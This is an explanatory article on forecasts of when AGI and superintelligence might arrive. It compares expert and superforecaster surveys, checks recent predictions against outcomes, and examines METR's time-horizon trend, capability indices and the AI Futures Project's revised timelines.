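| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
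| Does every task better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Does every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |

Legg's forecast and the panel's can both be right. An AI could match a typical person at most mental tasks in 2027 and still take two decades to outperform the best lawyers, accountants and teachers at nearly everything they do on a computer. Hassabis's forecast is harder to reconcile with the panel's. His standard requires at least as much originality, though it is less demanding about cost and the range of occupations, and his date is about 20 years earlier.

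### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Müller and Bostrom's results show the effect of selection. The median date for a 50% chance was 2048 or 2050 in three of their four groups, but 2040 among participants in the AGI conferences. The median for the whole sample was also 2040, partly because 65% of the AGI participants replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The AGI participants made up 42% of all responses.

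Grace's surveys are less prone to this problem because they go to everyone with a suitable publication whose address the team can find, but only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace explains that the invitation did not mention risk and that the team offered payment to attract people with no special interest in the subject. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given an earlier date. Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

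Forecasters also have different incentives. Company leaders know about unreleased models, but a near date for AGI helps them raise money and recruit staff. Academic researchers have less to gain from any particular date, but also less reason to forecast carefully, because nobody can check a forecast for 2047 for a long time. Metaculus scores its forecasters for accuracy, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. Scoring works much better for questions that close within a year or two than for questions about superintelligence.

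### How wording and statistics move the dates

Grace and colleagues found that answers depended on how they asked about timing, as well as on whether they asked about tasks or occupations. They gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and asked when each would be reached. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability within each. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines that could do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published figure of 2047 combines the two.

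Researchers also have to turn each person's few answers into a complete forecast and then combine the forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps require judgement. Using the mean instead of the median, for example, can change the result by decades. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people gave dates centuries away.

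The Forecasting Research Institute corrected one of its results for a related reason. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would later say each best matched reality. The report originally treated the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. But someone almost certain of moderate progress might still have expected 20% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute revised the report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed this out.

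The AGI question of 2026 avoids this error because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. However, the forecast is still about a vote, so if experts were slow to accept that AI had met the definition, the date would be later than the technology's arrival.

### Forecasts that people can now check

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but many shorter-term ones can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd writes about AI and is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Todd's own forecast was higher than most in the first two rows of the table.

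| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
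| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

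Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But according to Todd, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026.

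An older tournament gave a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, though the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts came closer on this question, but the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

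Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts again underestimated progress on two other tests, by 12.6 percentage points on a test of computer use and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd's estimate of 70% to 90% is slightly higher. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected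 annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks well-known people's predictions. Of the five settled predictions, only the one about the mathematics olympiad came true. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. Five hand-picked predictions are far too few for a fair comparison with Todd's, but they show that an "only slightly optimistic" group can include some very bad forecasts.

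### What slow forecasts on benchmarks imply about AGI

If experts expected AI to need decades for mathematics that it finished within a year or two, their dates for AGI may also be too late, because they probably based both forecasts on the same view of how quickly AI was improving. The panel also gave its dates in April and May 2026, before most of the year's largest mathematical results. By then, both the experts and the superforecasters already expected AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier.

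However, there are several reasons not to move the AGI dates by the same amount. Tests such as FrontierMath have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easy to train on. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the jobs that are hardest for AI. Forecasters were much more accurate on the share of work done with AI than on these tests, and were right that GDP and employment would change little. Those measures also depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI, but they are closer than a mathematics test to the work in the panel's definition.

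Test scores also exaggerate timing errors. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores rise slowly at first and then steeply, so a forecaster who is off by a year about when the steep rise happens can be off by 50 percentage points about the score.

How much to correct expert forecasts of AGI depends on whether forecasters tend to be wrong by a constant factor or by a constant number of years. Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years after making the forecast, but it reached 94% after about one. If experts were wrong about AGI by the same factor of five, their median of 2050 would move to about 2031, while an error of the same four years would move it to about 2046. The record so far doesn't show which correction is better, or whether either is right.

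Forecasts of AGI have sometimes been too early. In July 2023, The Decoder reported that Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, but the question was still open in summer 2026. Researchers have also moved their predictions later in the past. Of 18 tasks that Grace asked about in both 2016 and later surveys, the predicted dates moved later for 15 and earlier for three.

Superforecasters may also have revised their forecasts more than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, they gave only about a 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, judged by whether Nick Bostrom agreed that it did, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. By 2026, they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert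 did.

The record therefore supports earlier dates than the panel's medians, especially for abilities that are easy to test. It gives weaker support to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, because the forecasts that failed were mostly about skills where AI was already improving fast, and AGI also requires skills where its progress is slower.

### From general AI to superintelligence

Far fewer people have forecast how long superintelligence would take after AGI. The main surveys asked respondents to assume that human-level AI existed, then estimate the chance of much better AI within two years and within 30 years.

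| Forecasters | Starting point | End point | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses every person in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | Same | Same | 5% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | AI is vastly better than people in all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
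| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Superintelligent AI | 50% within 28 months |

Grace's respondents also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That is surprisingly high given their 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years, but the two answers are consistent if the feedback takes several years to build up, or if it speeds up technology without producing AI that is far better than humans in every profession.

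The forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter interval, even though theirs starts from a lower level of AI and so should take longer. Weakly general AI could still be worse than people at many jobs, whereas Grace's starting point is AI that already does everything better and more cheaply. The most likely explanation is that the groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. Metaculus forecasters may also take rapid change more seriously than most researchers do, and they answered three years later.

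Forecasters' median answer to Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a question written by a user called casens, has fallen, though not steadily. It was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025, 33 in October 2025 and 28 in mid-2026. The spread is more informative than these changes. In mid-2026 the middle half of the forecast ran from about eight months to almost ten years. A year earlier, forecasters gave a 12% chance that the interval would be longer than 50 years.

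The Metaculus forecasts are not very consistent with each other either. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI, although a superintelligence should easily pass the general AI tests. Medians of lopsided forecasts do not add up exactly, and a proper calculation would probably give a later date. The two groups of forecasters may also hold different views, since only 357 people had answered the question about the interval, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

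The scenario in *AI 2027* has the shortest interval, with AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of that pace, the same change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay the change further unless AI sped up the research.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That date is the early end of a range, so it does not conflict with a median many years later. All these forecasts of the interval between AGI and superintelligence are weaker evidence than the forecasts of AGI. Respondents had to imagine a technology that did not exist and then predict what it would do next, and their predictions cannot be scored against past cases because nothing comparable has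 happened.

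## What measured progress implies about dates

Researchers can also estimate dates by measuring how fast AI is improving and calculating when it would reach a given level if the trend continued. The best-known trend comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Extending the trend is simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to say how any point on it relates to AGI.

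### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR first pays people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four would count as two hours long.

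An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, P, to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task.

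The curve describes an average. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because each problem could go to a different person. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

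### The results of November 2026

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models soon became too good for the tasks to measure their abilities well. METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, but had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the other times.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

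Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on new, harder tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that puts recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. At this pace, the difference between 27 and 40 hours is only two months of progress.

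Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to the original prediction, though it comes from different tasks.

Several analyses suggest that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR found that noise in task lengths biases the horizons upward. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything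 from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which would also affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The measured horizon also depends on the tasks used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning tests. It reports that the horizon doubles every 4.8 months and that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 38 hours, compared with METR's figure of 12 hours for the same model.

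Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from models improving within this easier range. The leading models passed it some time ago, so this problem casts less doubt on the recent trend.

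### Extending the trend to a month and a year

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every D months, the time until it reaches T hours is:

months = D · log₂(T/27)

The horizon must double 2.6 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 6.2 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a month in about September 2027 and a year in about October 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, the dates are June 2028 and July 2030.

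| Assumption | Time until one working month | Time until one working year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| Present horizon 2.3 times lower, doubling every 3.6 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 9 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% slower than the last | 10 months | 29 months |

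The doubling time matters most. A return to the older pace moves the one-year date by 21 months, while even a large error in the present horizon moves it by only about four. The shape of the trend matters more the further one extends it. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

METR prefers a steady exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite. It has also seen no sign of a slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. But the pace can change, as it did when the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, and nobody has measured AI on tasks that take people a year.

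### Why a one-year horizon is not AGI

According to METR, even an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. But people often read its chart as a forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

A 50% success rate is too low for most work. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would fail at half of all year-long tasks. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time at 500-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about 20 hours. METR does not publish horizons for 99% reliability, because it would need many more tasks and one faulty task could distort the result.

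METR's main tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In November METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

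The human times come from people new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who may need two hours for something an experienced colleague could do much faster. A model that can do tasks that take a newcomer eight hours therefore can't necessarily do those that take an experienced employee just as long.

OpenAI's records give some idea of how much these differences matter. According to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026), the company's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried those two models and four others on work from its own office, and none met the standard it expects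 of an employee.

Software is also one of AI's strongest fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon for some kind of office work were a hundredth of the horizon for software, that work would lag software by 6.6 doublings, or two years at the recent pace and almost four at the older one.

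These are all reasons to expect AGI later than the extrapolated date, but it could also arrive earlier, because it needs only the ability of a typical person. Few people ever work for a year on one indivisible task without help or feedback, so an AI might qualify if, in every field, it reliably completed tasks that take people a few days.

### Scoring AGI out of 100

A broader test would cover the abilities that time horizons leave out. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and give each of ten areas 10% of the total:

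- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At the same rate, AI would reach 100% in early 2029.

The date is much less reliable than the scores. It is based on two models, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so there is no trend to extrapolate in the area where AI was weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a gap. A system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it learned nothing from one day to the next. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting ten faculties separately, but that leaves no single number to extrapolate.

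The test also measures ability only up to the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so none of the proofs of 2026 could raise the score. This limit is reasonable for a test of AGI, since extra skill at mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory, but it means the score cannot help predict when superintelligence will arrive.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

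Ho and colleagues deal with the ceiling in another way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Their method links many benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

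The number α describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above that level scores 73%, and one 20 points above scores 88%. Researchers can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach.

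Such a scale is good for detecting changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which tests models without external tools, though there was too little early data for a firm conclusion.

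A date for AGI also requires a score that corresponds to AGI, and nobody has established one. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index when they failed its test of office work. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether a gain of one point means the same improvement at 120 as at 180. A straight line on the chart therefore does not establish that AI is improving steadily. The same objection applies to time horizons, as Fithian's results show.

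Forecasters can partly avoid this difficulty by linking a measure to a practical effect, such as how much AI speeds up a company's engineers.

### How the AI Futures model turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project uses a computer model to do this. It forecasts three milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
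| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

None of these is exactly AGI. An Automated Coder might be very bad at other work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is far above a typical person but may still fall short of the strictest definition of superintelligence.

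The model projects the growth of effective compute (physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) and estimates how much an Automated Coder would need. As AI takes over coding and then research, software improves faster through the feedback loop described earlier. The forecasters also estimate AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments. They give a range for each uncertain quantity and run the model many times with different values to get a probability for each date.

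METR's time horizons were at first used to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, and extend that trend to the level expected of an Automated Coder. For example, if uplift were 3 and the doubling time six months, uplift would reach 5 after six months and 9 after a year. They also use the growth of AI companies' revenue as a check.

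### How the forecasts have moved since *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, automated coding and superintelligence both arrive during 2027. The AI Futures Project team's dates have since moved later and then earlier again. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, had a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder alone. News reports described this as a delay, but the team complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors.

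*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and reduced the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

A rough calculation shows how much each change contributed. AI's 80% horizon was about three hours in April 2026. If the trend were a plain exponential and a working year were 2,000 hours, the old assumptions would put the Automated Coder 60 months away. The shorter doubling time reduces this to 44 months, and the lower requirement further reduces it to 38. That is still mid-2029, a year later than Kokotajlo's median, so the forecast must also have assumed that progress would speed up.

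The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In August Kokotajlo, who had the team's earliest forecast, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that they all now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that developers do not deliberately slow down much.

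### The evidence behind the November revision

The main reason for the revision was the assessment of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier. The Chinese report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (ifeng, 2026) gives the details. Scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29 points a year from October 2025, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The part of the acceleration due to AI is therefore roughly:

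1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and compared the results with those of several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping runs with 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
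| Extending the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They also tried a simple model by Tom Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Davidson's colleagues at Forethought think there is only about an even chance that they can.

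The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, because most use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. Most tests in Anthropic's index have clear goals and checkable answers, so the acceleration may be much smaller for work that needs judgement. Self-reports of uplift may also be too high, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speedup from AI, so their dates will be too late if the feedback loop is strong.

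They also could not establish why their model had been wrong. This is a good reason to distrust its original dates, but it also makes the filtered version less convincing. That version keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model, so it relies on the part of the model they had least reason to trust.

### Criticism of the extrapolations

The blogger titotal published the best-known criticism of the original *AI 2027* model in June 2025. Among other things, titotal objected to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the last. The horizon would then become infinite after ten times the first doubling time, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, and titotal saw little evidence for such a curve. Eli Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model but still expected growth to speed up. An AI that could do everything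 people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point.

Lifland's argument supports an eventual acceleration but does not show when it would begin. The doubling time has since fallen by about half, which is consistent with either an accelerating trend or a single change of pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues still said that disagreement over this assumption could lead to "vastly different predictions".

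Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a different criticism, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam compares the horizons that public benchmarks imply for particular models with those models' results on real work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

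The size of the gap affects the forecasts less than the slower growth does. If horizons on real work were 33 times shorter but doubled just as quickly, they would be five doublings, or 18 months, behind. If they were 33 times shorter and doubled every seven months, AI would not reach a one-year horizon until mid-2033.

However, the data cover only four months, and real tasks differ from benchmarks in ways unrelated to ability. For example, some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible. If 20% were, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% success at any task length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. The gap also looks much smaller at 50% success, where OpenAI's agents seem to be about 10 times worse than METR's horizon implies, instead of 33 times.

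The criticism applies more directly to METR's trend than to the latest AI Futures forecast, because Lifland and colleagues had already stopped relying on time horizons alone. Their November dates depend mostly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which outsiders cannot fully check because of the redactions. Depending on its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, METR found that scores had risen 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it sped up progress by a factor of 1.08 to 2.5. A value near the middle of that range moved the earliest model-based date from Lifland's team forward by almost two years, but a value at the bottom would have given the team little reason to abandon its August forecast.
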